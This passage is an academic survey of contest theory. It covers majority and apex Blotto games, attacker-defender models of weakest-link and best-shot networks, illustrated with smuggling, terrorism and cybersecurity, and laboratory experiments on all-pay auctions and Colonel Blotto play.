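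Duffy and Matros tested both objectives in their 2017 experiment with 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, two students divided 120 tokens each among four items and won items by lottery. Under one rule they earned the points of the items they won, out of 100. Under the other, the student with more than 50 points got all 100. Every student played 20 rounds under each rule. Half of the students saw one set of item values and half saw another:

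- **Items worth 35, 30, 25 and 10.** Any two of the first three make a majority, so the last item is never pivotal.
- **Items worth 45, 25, 20 and 10.** The largest item makes a majority with any other, and the three smaller ones make a majority together. The largest is pivotal three times in four and each of the others one time in four.

| Item values | Objective | Predicted tokens | Average tokens spent |
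|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Count | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Count | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |

The item worth 10 points is the easiest to compare across games because its value never changes. Students spent 19 tokens on it when it could decide the majority, 8 or 9 when they were playing for points, and 4 when it could decide nothing. On average, they noticed which items were pivotal. They also spent more than predicted on the item worth 30. Duffy and Matros suggest that some students expected their opponents to go for the most valuable item and shifted tokens to the second most valuable.

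Individual choices fit the predictions less well. More than half of the bids on the useless item were above zero, and students' bids were further from the predictions under the majority objective than under the count objective. Duffy and Matros report that the predicted allocation was the best reply to the average bids in all four cases. This test is limited because the students faced opponents whose bids varied, rather than an average opponent.

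### One large battlefield and several small ones

With the second set of values, the majority contest is an apex game, which a player wins by taking the large battlefield and any one of the small ones, or by taking all the small ones. Montero and colleagues studied two apex games from Young's work on lobbying, using the larger-wins rule and giving each player 120 tokens. The battlefields were worth 2, 1, 1 and 1 in one game, and 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the other.

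No formula gives the equilibrium, and the second game has 9.4 million possible allocations. The researchers treated allocations that differ only in the order of the small battlefields as one, which left about 430,000. They solved the game using only a few of these, added the 25 others that did best against the solution, and repeated this until no allocation won more than half the time against it. The resulting strategy uses 821 allocations.

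In equilibrium, the large battlefield receives 50 per cent of the tokens in the first game and 58 per cent in the second, although it has only 40 and 43 per cent of the value. Young had reported 56 per cent for the second game. If each battlefield were a lottery, Lake's formula would give 50 and 64 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the time, players in equilibrium also spread their tokens over more battlefields than a majority requires, which Montero and colleagues call hedging.

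Hedging can help a player win a majority of three equal battlefields. Suppose a player sends 60 tokens to each of two battlefields chosen at random. A rival who sends 61, 58 and 1 wins two times in three. The rival takes the battlefield that the player abandoned and, unless that is the one with 61 tokens, also wins there by 61 to 60.

In the experiment, 148 students at the University of Nottingham played 45 rounds in fixed pairs for 50 pence a win. Some played the version with three equal battlefields, and the others played one of the apex games.

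| | Three equal battlefields | Values 2, 1, 1, 1 | Values 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of tokens on the large battlefield | 33% | 50% | 58% |
| Observed share | 35% | 42% | 49% |
| Predicted frequency of allocations with no hedging | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Observed frequency | 42% | 32% | 31% |
| How often the best reply to observed play wins | 66% | 67% | 66% |

(With three equal battlefields, the "large" one is the battlefield listed first on the screen.)

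The students gave the large battlefield a share of their budget clearly above its share of the total value only in the game with five battlefields, and even there they gave it less than in equilibrium. They usually sent a battlefield either almost nothing or a large round amount, while the equilibrium spreads the amounts more smoothly. They hedged more as the rounds went on, and by the end the share of allocations covering every battlefield was close to the prediction in both apex games.

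The last row of the table shows how often an opponent with hindsight could have beaten the students by exploiting these mistakes. In equilibrium this would be 50 per cent. The students did better than a player who wrongly used a count solution, which the best reply beats 73 per cent of the time with four battlefields and 81 per cent with five. They were also no easier to beat with five battlefields than with three, although simple rules of thumb do worse with five.

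The students who changed their allocations most from one round to the next won most. Putting more on the large battlefield, as the equilibrium strategy does, didn't help. In the game with five battlefields, the best reply to the students' play was to send 11 tokens to the large battlefield and divide the rest among the small ones. Students who noticed their opponents' habits therefore had a reason to move further from the equilibrium.

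## Attackers and defenders

In a majority contest, both sides need the same number of battlefields, but a burglar needs only one open window while the homeowner has to close them all. The homeowner is a defender with a weakest-link objective, and each window is a target. Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this objective with a circular island where each resident builds a stretch of the dike, and the lowest stretch sets everyone's protection. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, apply the objective to terrorism, because voters often judge a government by whether it prevents every attack. They cite the IRA's message after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher: "We only have to be lucky once."

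A best-shot network, by contrast, survives if the defender holds any one of its targets. A company that keeps copies of its records in four places loses them only if an attacker destroys all four. The side with the weakest-link objective can also be a lawbreaker. Chowdhury et al. (2016) give the example of a price-fixing cartel, which stays hidden only as long as its least careful member does.

### One attack against a level defence

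A smuggling ring wants to open a route into a country with n border crossings. One route is worth 2 million euros to the ring, and a second adds nothing. The customs service loses 10 million if any route opens. Both sides choose at the same time how much to spend at each crossing, and neither gets its money back. The ring opens a route wherever it outspends customs, and customs wins ties. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solve this game for any number of targets and any stakes.

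In one equilibrium, customs draws a random amount h and spends it at each of the n crossings. The ring picks one crossing at random, or none, and spends x there. Customs pays n·h and keeps the ring out if x is at most h, so its expected payoff is 10·P(x ≤ h) − n·h. This equals n·[(10/n)·P(x ≤ h) − h], which is n times the payoff in an all-pay auction for a player with a stake of 10/n. The game therefore reduces to a single all-pay auction in which the ring's stake is 2 million and customs' stake is 10/n million.

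With four crossings, customs has 2.5 million at stake at each crossing and the ring has 2 million. Customs draws h evenly between 0 and 2 million. The ring stays home a fifth of the time and otherwise draws its spending from the same range. Customs earns an average of 0.5 million per crossing, or 2 million in total. With five crossings, the stakes are equal and both sides earn nothing on average. With ten, customs is the weaker bidder and leaves the whole border open half the time.

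| Crossings | Ring stays at home | Customs gives up | Ring gets through | Customs' average spending (millions) | Customs' payoff | Ring's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 10% | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 40% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 75% | 87.5% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.5 |

In general, a defender with n targets earns its own stake minus n times the attacker's, or zero if that is negative. Its spending rises with the number of targets until its payoff reaches zero, then falls as it gives up more often.

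Trying a second crossing at the same time doesn't improve the ring's chance of success. Customs guards every crossing at the same level, so if the smaller of two attacks gets through, the larger one does too. The ring therefore wastes whatever it spends on the smaller attack.

Kovenock and Roberson prove that the attacker strikes at most one target in every equilibrium of this game. Suppose the ring sometimes tried two crossings. Customs could then make its defences at all crossings rise and fall together without changing its average spending, and a double attack would succeed only as often as the better of its two parts alone. Customs must do at least this well in equilibrium, so the ring would save money by dropping the second attack.

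When the ring tries only one crossing at a time, it doesn't matter to customs whether its spending at one crossing is related to its spending at another, and with four crossings customs could also draw each amount independently. But with ten crossings, whenever customs leaves one unguarded, it has to leave them all unguarded. If each were unguarded half the time independently of the others, the ring could spend a cent at every crossing and almost always find one open.

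Arce and colleagues add a second method of attack, such as suicide attacks, which is more effective for its cost but comes only in whole units. The attacker still strikes at most one target and sometimes none, and doesn't always use the second method. It uses that method more often when the two sides are closer in strength or when the method becomes cheaper.

### What backups are worth

In a best-shot network the roles are reversed. The attacker has to beat the defender at every target and spends the same amount at each, while the defender guards one target at random. If the company with four copies of its records has 10 million at stake and the attacker has 2 million, the conflict reduces to an all-pay auction with stakes of 10 million for the company and 0.5 million for the attacker, and the company earns 9.5 million on average.

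Kovenock and Roberson also consider systems that contain both kinds of network, where the defender must hold every network and the attacker needs to take only one. The formulas above still apply if the number of targets is replaced by a sum in which each weakest-link network of n targets counts as n and each best-shot network of n targets counts as 1/n. In their illustration, three pairs of targets form weakest-link networks and two groups of five form best-shot networks, so the sixteen targets are as hard to defend as 6.4 crossings. An attacker strong enough to attack every time chooses a given pair 31 per cent of the time and a given group of five only 3 per cent of the time.

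Customs could use the same idea by building a second gate behind the first at each of its four crossings. The ring would have to get past both gates, so each crossing would count as a half. Customs' payoff would rise from 2 to 6 million, before the cost of the gates, even though it would guard only one gate of each pair at any time.

### When each front is a lottery

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) keeps the same objectives but applies the lottery rule on every front. If customs spends d at a crossing and the ring spends a, customs holds the crossing with probability d/(d + a). The ring now does best to spend the same amount at every crossing, because its first euros at each one raise its chances most. A small attack can also succeed where a larger one fails.

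An extra euro spent at a crossing raises customs' expected winnings by 10·q·a/(a + d)² and the ring's by 2·q·d/(a + d)², where a is the ring's spending there, d is customs' spending there, and q is the probability that customs holds all the other crossings. In equilibrium both amounts equal 1, so customs spends five times as much as the ring and holds each crossing five times in six. With four crossings, customs holds them all 48 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.6 million. Its payoff falls to zero at six crossings. With n > 6 crossings, it takes part with probability 5/(n − 1) and otherwise spends nothing.

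| Crossings | Customs gives up, larger wins | Customs gives up, lottery | Ring gets through, larger wins | Ring gets through, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 44% | 75% | 81% |
| 20 | 75% | 74% | 87.5% | 91% |

The defender's best strategy is similar under both rules, but the attacker does best to strike one target under the larger-wins rule and all of them under the lottery rule. Laboratory tests of the single-target prediction therefore also test which rule people respond to.

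Clark and Konrad show that with enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage at every front. For example, if each euro customs spent counted as three, its payoff would reach zero at sixteen crossings instead of six.

### When the attacker sees the defences

If the ring can watch the border before choosing where to try, customs has to spend its rival's full stake of 2 million at every crossing, as firm A did when it moved first in the licence contest. With four crossings this costs 8 million and leaves customs with 2 million, the same as when the ring could not watch. With ten crossings it would cost 20 million, so customs gives up and the ring earns 2 million instead of the 1 million it earned when it could not watch. Being watched does not lower customs' average payoff in this game, though with four crossings customs spends more and the ring does not attack.

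Arce and colleagues prefer simultaneous moves because a defender can often conceal its forces or move patrols at random faster than an attacker can react. Sequential moves suit walls and other permanent installations, and they make the analysis much simpler when the defender values its targets separately and a loss at one leaves the others intact.

*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) studies a defender who divides a budget among several sites before an attacker chooses one to strike. Suppose the defender has 4 million to spend. A successful attack is worth 12 million to the attacker at a port, 6 million at a station and 2 million at a depot, and an attack on a site succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x) if the defender has spent x million there.

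The defender should first spend 1 million on the port, which lowers the value of attacking it to 6 million, the same as the station. It should then divide the rest of its budget between the two so that they remain equally attractive to the attacker. The budget runs out with 3 million at the port and 1 million at the station, and an attack on either is then worth 3 million. The depot gets nothing because attacking it is worth only 2 million even without protection. The defender would protect it only with a budget above 7 million.

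The attacker's values determine this allocation, even if the defender's own losses are different. Suppose a successful attack would cost the defender 10 million at the port, 8 million at the station and 2 million at the depot. Any other division of the budget would make some site worth more than 3 million to the attacker. If the attacker would then strike the station, the station must have less than 1 million of protection. The defender would do better to return to the original allocation and take one cent away from the station, because the attacker would still strike there but would succeed less often. The same argument works for the port, so no other allocation can be an equilibrium.

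The attacker is indifferent between the port and the station, but the defender prefers an attack on the port, which would cost the defender 2.5 million on average, compared with 4 million for the station. Powell proves that the attacker strikes the site the defender prefers, because otherwise the defender could spend slightly less at the port and make it the more attractive target. If the defender ignored the attacker's values and equalised its own expected losses, it would spend 2.33 million on the port and 1.67 million on the station. The attacker would then strike the port, costing the defender 3 million on average.

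Extra protection can even increase the defender's losses. If the port received another million of protection that the defender could not move, an attack there would be worth only 2.4 million. The attacker would turn to the station, and the defender's average loss would rise from 2.5 to 4 million. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) finds this effect in a model in which the defender does not know how much the attacker values each site. The defender hedges against this uncertainty by protecting sites that might be attractive, but still sometimes leaves a site undefended and may refuse a free improvement in the security of another.

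### Many sites and many owners

Hedging becomes expensive when there are many similar sites. Suppose a successful attack on any of N sites would cost the defender 10 million euros, and the defender thinks the attacker is equally likely to choose each one. Each euro spent on every site costs N euros in total and saves at most 10, so with ten or more sites protection isn't worthwhile. In a 2005 report on the model, also called *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier concludes that protection is worthwhile only if the defender can concentrate on a few sites that are clearly more attractive than the rest.

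Separate owners may keep spending on protection even when there are too many sites for it to be worthwhile. Each owner gains by making its own site less attractive than its neighbours', and ignores the risk this passes on to them. Bier suggests that the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers in this way when it made the mail safer. With many sites, the owners' total spending can grow without limit, although the best total would be zero. An insurer that covers many owners has a reason to discourage such spending, since it pays for the damage whichever site is attacked.

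Besides guarding individual sites, a defender can spend on border defence and intelligence, which protect every site at once if they succeed. Powell (2007) includes this option in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*. The more sites there are, the better such spending compares with guarding each of them.

A defender can also raise the cost of attacking, for instance by threatening retaliation or making peaceful alternatives more attractive. In the example with the port and the station, an attacker who gave up 3.5 million by attacking would be deterred if the defender spent about 3.1 million in the right proportions. Bier and colleagues find that a higher cost of attacking can at first raise the best level of defence, by making deterrence achievable, and later lower it, by making attacks so unlikely that protection is hardly needed.

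These models fix how hard the attacker tries. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* lets the attacker choose its effort after seeing the defences, and finds that the attacker may respond to more protection by trying harder, to make up for its lower chance of success. Protection then helps less than a calculation with a fixed effort suggests.

### When secrecy helps

Bier and colleagues find that the defender should publish its allocation if protection is divisible and each extra euro adds less protection than the last. A defender that publishes can always choose the allocation it would have chosen in secret, and can often do better by steering the attacker towards a less damaging target.

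Air marshals are different because they can't be divided between flights. Suppose there are two equally valuable flights and one marshal. An attacker who knows which flight has the marshal will attack the other, while one who doesn't know will meet the marshal half the time. The airline should therefore keep secret which flight has the marshal, but it can announce that half of its flights carry one.

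Secrecy also helps a defender that knows something about its own sites that the attacker doesn't. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) describes a defender that wants to strengthen its weakest site but would reveal the weakness by doing so. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) likewise find that secrecy or deception can be strictly better than disclosure when the defender has private information, while disclosure is at least as good as secrecy when the attacker already knows everything the defender knows.

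Deception can also be useful if the attacker is unsure which targets are valuable. Network administrators set up decoy computers, known as honeypots, for this reason. A defender may also want to hide its spending from hackers who look for the best-protected machine because they infer that it holds something valuable or because they enjoy the challenge.

### Choosing the network

The defender can sometimes choose how its targets are connected. In earlier models of this choice, by Sanjeev Goyal, Adrien Vigier and Marcin Dziubiński among others, the best design is often a star, in which one well-guarded central node links all the rest. Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, objects that these models count only the surviving nodes, and so leave out what the connections are for.

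In Stupak's model, a node is worth as many units as it has links, and each link costs c. The attacker sees the network and chooses one node to strike, while the defender secretly chooses which nodes to protect. With ten nodes and enough resources to protect one, the defender of a star protects the centre 89 per cent of the time and loses about 1 unit out of 18 on average. In a fully connected network, the defender protects each node a tenth of the time and loses an average of 8.1 units out of 90. The star loses a smaller share, but a link adds at most 2 units of value, and the star leaves the defender better off than the fully connected network only if each link costs more than 1.8.

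Stupak finds that the star is the most secure connected network and the least efficient one. When the defender can protect few nodes, the best network often has a fully connected core and a sparse periphery. The calculation assumes that the attacker takes one node and the damage does not spread. In models where an attack spreads along the links, as a computer virus does, dense connections are more dangerous.

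### Paying for defence out of what it protects

So far the stakes have been fixed, but a country that spends more on its army has less left for an invader to take. In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025), an attacker and a defender each divide a fixed endowment between weapons and consumer goods. The lottery rule decides the conflict. If the attacker wins, it takes all the defender's goods. Otherwise, both sides keep their own.

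Suppose the defender has €10 million, the attacker has €5 million, and weapons cost both the same. In equilibrium the defender spends €2.76 million on weapons and the attacker spends €1.71 million, so the attacker wins 38 per cent of the time. The defender spends more because it gives up less by buying weapons. It would lose the goods it could have bought instead 38 per cent of the time, while the attacker's goods are not at risk.

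Chowdhury and Topolyan give a formula that puts the attacker's spending at 3.09 million in this case, which cannot be right. Against a defender who spends 2.76 million, the attacker would gain 0.73 million on average by spending 3.09 million and 1.06 million by spending 1.71 million. The error affects several of their results. The defender outspends the attacker only if its weapons cost less than twice as much as the attacker's, but they put this limit at three quarters as much. The game always has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies, but they report that it sometimes has none. The attacker always gains from a richer defender, but they find that it gains only if the defender's weapons cost more than half as much as the attacker's. The attacker also sometimes spends more when the defender's weapons become more expensive, but they find that it always spends less. Their main point, that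 a defender can outspend an attacker without any special aversion to losses, holds more widely than they claim.

A poor attacker produces nothing but weapons. In the example, this happens when its endowment is 1.71 million or less. An attacker with 1 million spends it all and wins 30 per cent of the time against a defender who spends 2.32 million. Chowdhury and Topolyan compare such attackers to bandits and criminal hackers, who live off what they take.

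They also apply the model to the war in Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine, the defender, spent 34 per cent of its national income on its military, and Russia spent 7.1 per cent. The model predicts that a rich attacker spends a small share of its wealth, because the attacker's spending depends on how much there is to take, not on how much it has. But the result about defenders who outspend attackers concerns amounts. Russia spent 149 billion dollars and Ukraine 64.7 billion, so the comparison of shares does not support that result.

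### Is the attacker favoured?

In the IRA's remark, a single success is a complete victory, and much of the attacker's advantage depends on that. Suppose customs lost 1 million for each of ten routes that opened and the ring gained 0.2 million for each, keeping the totals the same as before. The border would then be ten separate all-pay auctions, and customs would earn 0.8 million at each, or 8 million in all, compared with nothing under the weakest-link objective. A government that could persuade voters to judge it by total damage would therefore be in a much stronger position, as would an engineer who could replace a chain with a system that has backups.

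Another premise is that every target needs its own protection. If an informant inside the ring protected all the crossings at once, customs would earn 8 million regardless of the number of crossings.

Even with a pure weakest-link objective and separate costs, the attacker has the advantage only if the number of targets is large relative to the stakes. Customs breaks even at five crossings because it has five times as much at stake as the ring. If the ring also had to spend 5 euros to match each euro from customs, customs would make a profit with up to 24 crossings. Real stakes are hard to measure, so it is rarely obvious which side of the limit a conflict falls on. Attack statistics don't help much either, because with four crossings the ring gets through 40 per cent of the time and still earns nothing on average.

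The word "once" also implies that the attacker can keep trying. A defender who stops 95 per cent of attempts has only a 36 per cent chance of stopping twenty in a row, and will eventually fail if the attempts never end. Most of the models above have only one round of attack. Zhuang and colleagues point out that real attackers often strike again, or probe a system several times before they succeed, but a failed attempt can expose the attacker. If each failure had an even chance of ending the campaign, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding against this defender would be less than 10 per cent.

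## How people play these games

Experimenters can test the theory's predictions about how much people spend on average, how their choices spread over the possible amounts, which side abandons battlefields, and whether each choice is independent of the one before. In the laboratory they set the stakes, the budgets and the rule for winning, which an outside observer of a real contest would have to guess. Researchers can learn little from one choice about the probabilities behind it, so they pool the choices of many people over many rounds. Pooled choices can match an equilibrium even if nobody randomises, as in Nash's picture of a population whose members have fixed habits. Researchers can tell whether a person randomises only from the sequence of that person's choices.

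### Overspending in all-pay auctions

Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, had 120 economics students bid for prizes of 100 points (about $1.35). The students started with 1,000 points each and played ten rounds in fixed groups of 4, 8 or 12. Everyone paid their bid, win or lose, and heard all the bids after each round. In equilibrium, the bids in a round add up to 100 points on average, whatever the group size, and exceed that total about half the time. The students' bids exceeded it in 141 of 150 rounds. Only four students made a profit, of at most 19 points, and 102 lost money.

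The table comes from the bids that Gneezy and Smorodinsky published. The predictions, in brackets, are for the equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike.

| Group size | Total bids, round 1 | Total bids, round 10 | Bids of at most 1 point, round 10 | Bids of 90 or more, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 254 | 212 | 15% (22%) | 30% (3.5%) |
| 8 | 427 | 266 | 48% (52%) | 15% (1.5%) |
| 12 | 493 | 236 | 65% (66%) | 12% (1%) |

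The students learned to spend less, especially in the largest groups, but after ten rounds they still spent, together, more than twice what the prize was worth. About as many stayed out as the equilibrium predicts. Those who took part mostly avoided small bids, and many bid just under 100.

Gneezy and Smorodinsky report a close match with equilibrium for bids below about 5 points, but their predicted figures are for a cut-off of 1 point. The equilibrium formula predicts that 37, 65 and 76 per cent of bids are below 5 points in the three group sizes. The students' shares were 20, 50 and 67 per cent.

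Smaller groups overspend less. *Bimodal Bidding in Experimental All-Pay Auctions* (Ernst and Thöni, 2013) reports an experiment in which 52 students in St. Gallen bid for 100 points in groups of two or three. In fixed groups that could see all earlier bids, the average bid was 42 points in pairs and 37 in groups of three. Theory predicts 50 and 33, and the differences are small enough to be chance. But the bids again piled up near zero and near 100. In pairs, where theory predicts that every amount is equally likely, the standard deviation was 40 points instead of 29.

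Mostly the same students produced both clusters. Three quarters of them had a gap of at least 90 points between their lowest and highest bids, and students changed their bid from one round to the next 90 per cent of the time. When Ernst and Thöni gave students no feedback and new rivals in every round, the two clusters remained, but the students changed their bids less often and bid more, averaging 60 points in pairs and 41 in groups of three.

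### Why people bid too much and avoid the middle

People may overbid because they enjoy winning for its own sake. Roman Sheremeta tested this in 2010 by asking people to bid for a prize worth nothing. Some bid anyway, and they tended to be the people who overbid for real prizes. The result could also mean that these people misjudge both kinds of contest.

Joy of winning can matter a lot when the prize is small. If winning had been worth an extra 112 points, about $1.50, to each student in the groups of four, each group would have spent an average of 212 points, exactly as in the last round. But the students would also have bid more than the 100-point prize 22 per cent of the time, and none of the 120 students did so in the last round. Joy of winning can therefore explain the total spending, but not why no one bid more than the prize was worth.

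A love of risk explains the students' bids even less well. Gneezy and Smorodinsky calculated how fond of gambling the students would have to be for equilibrium play to produce those bids. Anyone that fond of gambling would turn down a sure 90 points for a coin toss between 50 and 100, which is hard to believe.

Errors are a better candidate explanation for overspending. In 1998 Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt worked out a logit equilibrium for the all-pay auction, in which people choose bids with higher expected payoffs more often than worse ones and correctly expect others to err in the same way. Errors push spending up because nobody can bid less than zero. The effect grows with the number of bidders, since each should then bid very little and has less room to err downward.

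This fits the first round, in which spending rose with group size, but by the last round spending no longer did. Gneezy and Smorodinsky suggest that students consider the number of rivals when deciding whether to take part, but not when they then choose a bid. Three or four students took part in each group, whatever its size. Mistakes are more expensive against eleven rivals than against three, which would explain why students in the large groups learned faster to stay out.

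Ernst and Thöni explain the two clusters with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Each further point lost hurts less than the one before. By Ernst and Thöni's estimates, losing 80 points feels only 23 per cent worse than losing 40, so a person prepared to risk 40 might as well risk 80 and win more often.

If a bidder values a gain of g at g^α and a loss of l at −λ·l^α, the equilibrium follows from the usual indifference condition. In a pair, the chance that a player bids at most b, where b is a fraction of the prize, is

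λb^α / (λb^α + (1 − b)^α).

When α and λ are both 1, this is b, the even spread found earlier. Ernst and Thöni estimate that α = 0.30 and λ = 0.87. With these values, each player bids less than 5 points 26 per cent of the time and more than 95 points 32 per cent of the time.

They chose these estimates to fit the same bids, so the fit is not an independent test. The value of λ is also odd, because most studies find that losses weigh more than gains, which would put it above 1. Ernst and Thöni speculate that people like to compete. The estimates also don't explain the heavy spending in larger groups. Four bidders with these preferences would spend about 92 points between them, less than half of what Gneezy and Smorodinsky's students spent, so the clusters and the overspending probably have different causes.

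### Two hundred tokens against 120

Players with use-it-or-lose-it budgets cannot overspend, so the Colonel Blotto game is a cleaner test of how they divide their resources. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) paired 128 students at Purdue University. In each pair, one player divided 200 tokens and the other 120 among eight boxes of equal value. They played 15 rounds under the larger-wins rule and 15 under the lottery rule.

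| | Stronger player's share of boxes | Weaker player's share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger-wins rule, predicted | 70% | 30% |
| Larger-wins rule, observed | 71% | 29% |
| Lottery rule, predicted | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Lottery rule, observed | 64% | 36% |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weaker player wins 30 per cent of the boxes against the stronger player's equilibrium strategy with any allocation that uses all the tokens and puts at most 50 in each box.

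Under the larger-wins rule, both players should send between 0 and 50 tokens to each box, and only 0.5 per cent of the amounts were above 50. The weaker players often left boxes empty, while the stronger players usually put tokens in every box. As in the all-pay auctions, both chose very small and moderately large amounts more often than they should have.

Under the lottery rule, the equilibrium is for the stronger player to put 25 tokens in every box and the weaker player 15. The amounts centred on these values, but even in the last five rounds only 43 per cent of the stronger players' amounts were exactly 25, and only 37 per cent of the weaker players' were exactly 15. These shares had hardly changed since the first five rounds. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the random draws made learning difficult, since a good allocation can lose to a bad one.

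The students did worst at making each round's allocation independent of the last. A stronger player who always put 25 tokens in each box would lose half the boxes to a rival who noticed and put 30 tokens in each of four. Yet under the larger-wins rule, when students were randomly matched with a new rival each round, the stronger players sent a box the same amount as in the previous round 52 per cent of the time, and the weaker players 36 per cent. Players were also more likely to stick with a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect.

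When the same two students met in every round, the shares of repeated amounts fell to 18 and 24 per cent, and the hot box effect disappeared. Students therefore seem to have repeated amounts partly because a rival who had never met them could not exploit the habit. The highest earner among the players who met strangers kept a box's amount unchanged 77 times out of a possible 112, compared with 24 times for the highest earner among those with a fixed rival.

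The students put more tokens into the first four boxes than into the last four, possibly because the cursor started in the first box. All eight boxes were alike, so there was no strategic reason to favor the first four.

### The 120-troop tournament

In 2012 Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published the results of a tournament in which each participant divided 120 troops among six battlefields and used that allocation against every other participant. A player scored a point for each battlefield where they had more troops than their opponent, and neither player scored for a tie.

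The winning entry was 31, 31, 31, 23, 2 and 2. The table shows how this entry and an even split perform against each of the nine most common entries, averaged over the possible orders of the battlefields. Some kinds of entry have more than one rank because participants put the same numbers in different orders. The last column comes from a simulation described below.

| Popular entry | Rank among participants' entries | Average points for the winning entry against it | Average points for an even split against it | Rank in simulated learning |
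|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 7 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| 120, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 21, 21, 21, 21, 21, 15 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 0 | 6, 9 | 3.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 40, 40, 40, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Nobody could compare all of the more than 234 million possible allocations. Arad and Rubinstein infer that people reason step by step about a few features: how many battlefields to reinforce, which ones, and what the last digit of each number should be. A player who expects even splits gives up one or two battlefields and sends 24 or 30 troops to each of the others. A player who expects 30 sends 31. A player who expects opponents to leave some battlefields empty sends one troop there, and a player who expects one troop sends two. The winning entry is a step or two ahead of the popular ones on each feature.

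Equilibrium does little to predict these choices. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* gives one equilibrium, in which players pair up the battlefields and split 40 troops at random within each pair. Each player then scores 2.93 points on average. Dividing troops evenly across all the battlefields would score just as well against a rival who plays this way, and it does badly in the tournament only because other participants are predictable.

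The paper also proves that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each battlefield is part of some equilibrium strategy. No equilibrium strategy includes an allocation that uses only one or two battlefields. No allocation in this game can be ruled out on the grounds that another always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

It instead simulates two players who learn by the process that Julia Robinson studied, each replying to the other's average past play, for 50 million rounds. To make this feasible, the simulation ignores the order of the battlefields, which leaves 436,140 allocations. The players end up using 11,008 of them. Eight of the nine most common entries in the tournament are among the simulation's 30 most frequent allocations, and the even split is the most common in both. The tournament's winning entry ranks 272nd in the simulation.

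That prediction is much more specific than equilibrium alone provides, and surprisingly accurate. The match does not show that the participants learned in this way, because they each submitted one allocation and had no past rounds to learn from. The comparison is also rough, since it treats the same split of troops across battlefields in a different order as a different entry for the participants but not for the simulation. The simulation also never settles on sending all 120 troops to one battlefield, which was the participants' fourth most common entry.

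Step-by-step reasoning explains play in the all-pay auction less well. In *Going... going... wrong*, Rasooly (2022) picks the all-pay auction with evenly spread private stakes as one of two simple settings that best distinguish such reasoning from equilibrium. Suppose stakes lie between 0 and 100 and a player expects the rival to bid at random in the same range. A bid of b then wins with probability b/100, so its expected winnings are less than b for any stake below 100, and the player bids nothing. A player who expects a bid of nothing bids one cent, and a player who expects one cent bids two. In equilibrium, a player with a stake of 90 bids 40.5.

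Ernst and Thöni cite an experiment by Wieland Müller and Andrew Schotter in which people competed in groups of four, with each person knowing only their own ability. In equilibrium, effort would have risen smoothly with ability, but participants tended to choose either high effort or none at all. The theory that people start from random bids and reason a few steps from there cannot explain the high efforts either.

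### Attacking one target or all four

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested the weakest-link game with four targets. A defender won 200 tokens by holding all four, and an attacker won 40 or 80 by taking at least one. Both sides paid what they spent, whether they won or lost. The 96 students switched roles halfway through each treatment and faced a new rival each round.

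When the prize is 40, the attacker's stake is a fifth of the defender's, the same ratio as for the smuggling ring and the customs service. The predictions in the table are in brackets.

| | Larger wins, prize 40 | Larger wins, prize 80 | Lottery, prize 40 | Lottery, prize 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes at most one target | 89% (100%) | 81% (100%) | 54% (0%) | 51% (0%) |
| Defender protects all four | 87% (100%) | 62% (63%) | 92% (100%) | 84% (83%) |
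| Attacker succeeds | 33% (40%) | 68% (69%) | 51% (52%) | 68% (74%) |
| Attacker's average spending per target | 4.4 (4) | 7.7 (6.3) | 4.4 (3.2) | 7.8 (5.3) |
| Defender's average spending per target | 24.4 (20) | 15.8 (15.6) | 19.4 (16.1) | 19.3 (13.1) |

Under the larger-wins rule, attackers mostly concentrated on one target, as the theory predicts. Under the lottery rule they should have spread their tokens evenly across all four targets, but they covered all four only 24 per cent of the time with the smaller prize and 32 per cent with the larger one. An earlier version, *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, reports that attackers chose a single target more than 80 per cent of the time under the larger-wins rule and almost 45 per cent under the lottery rule. The later version's figures also count rounds in which the attacker did nothing.

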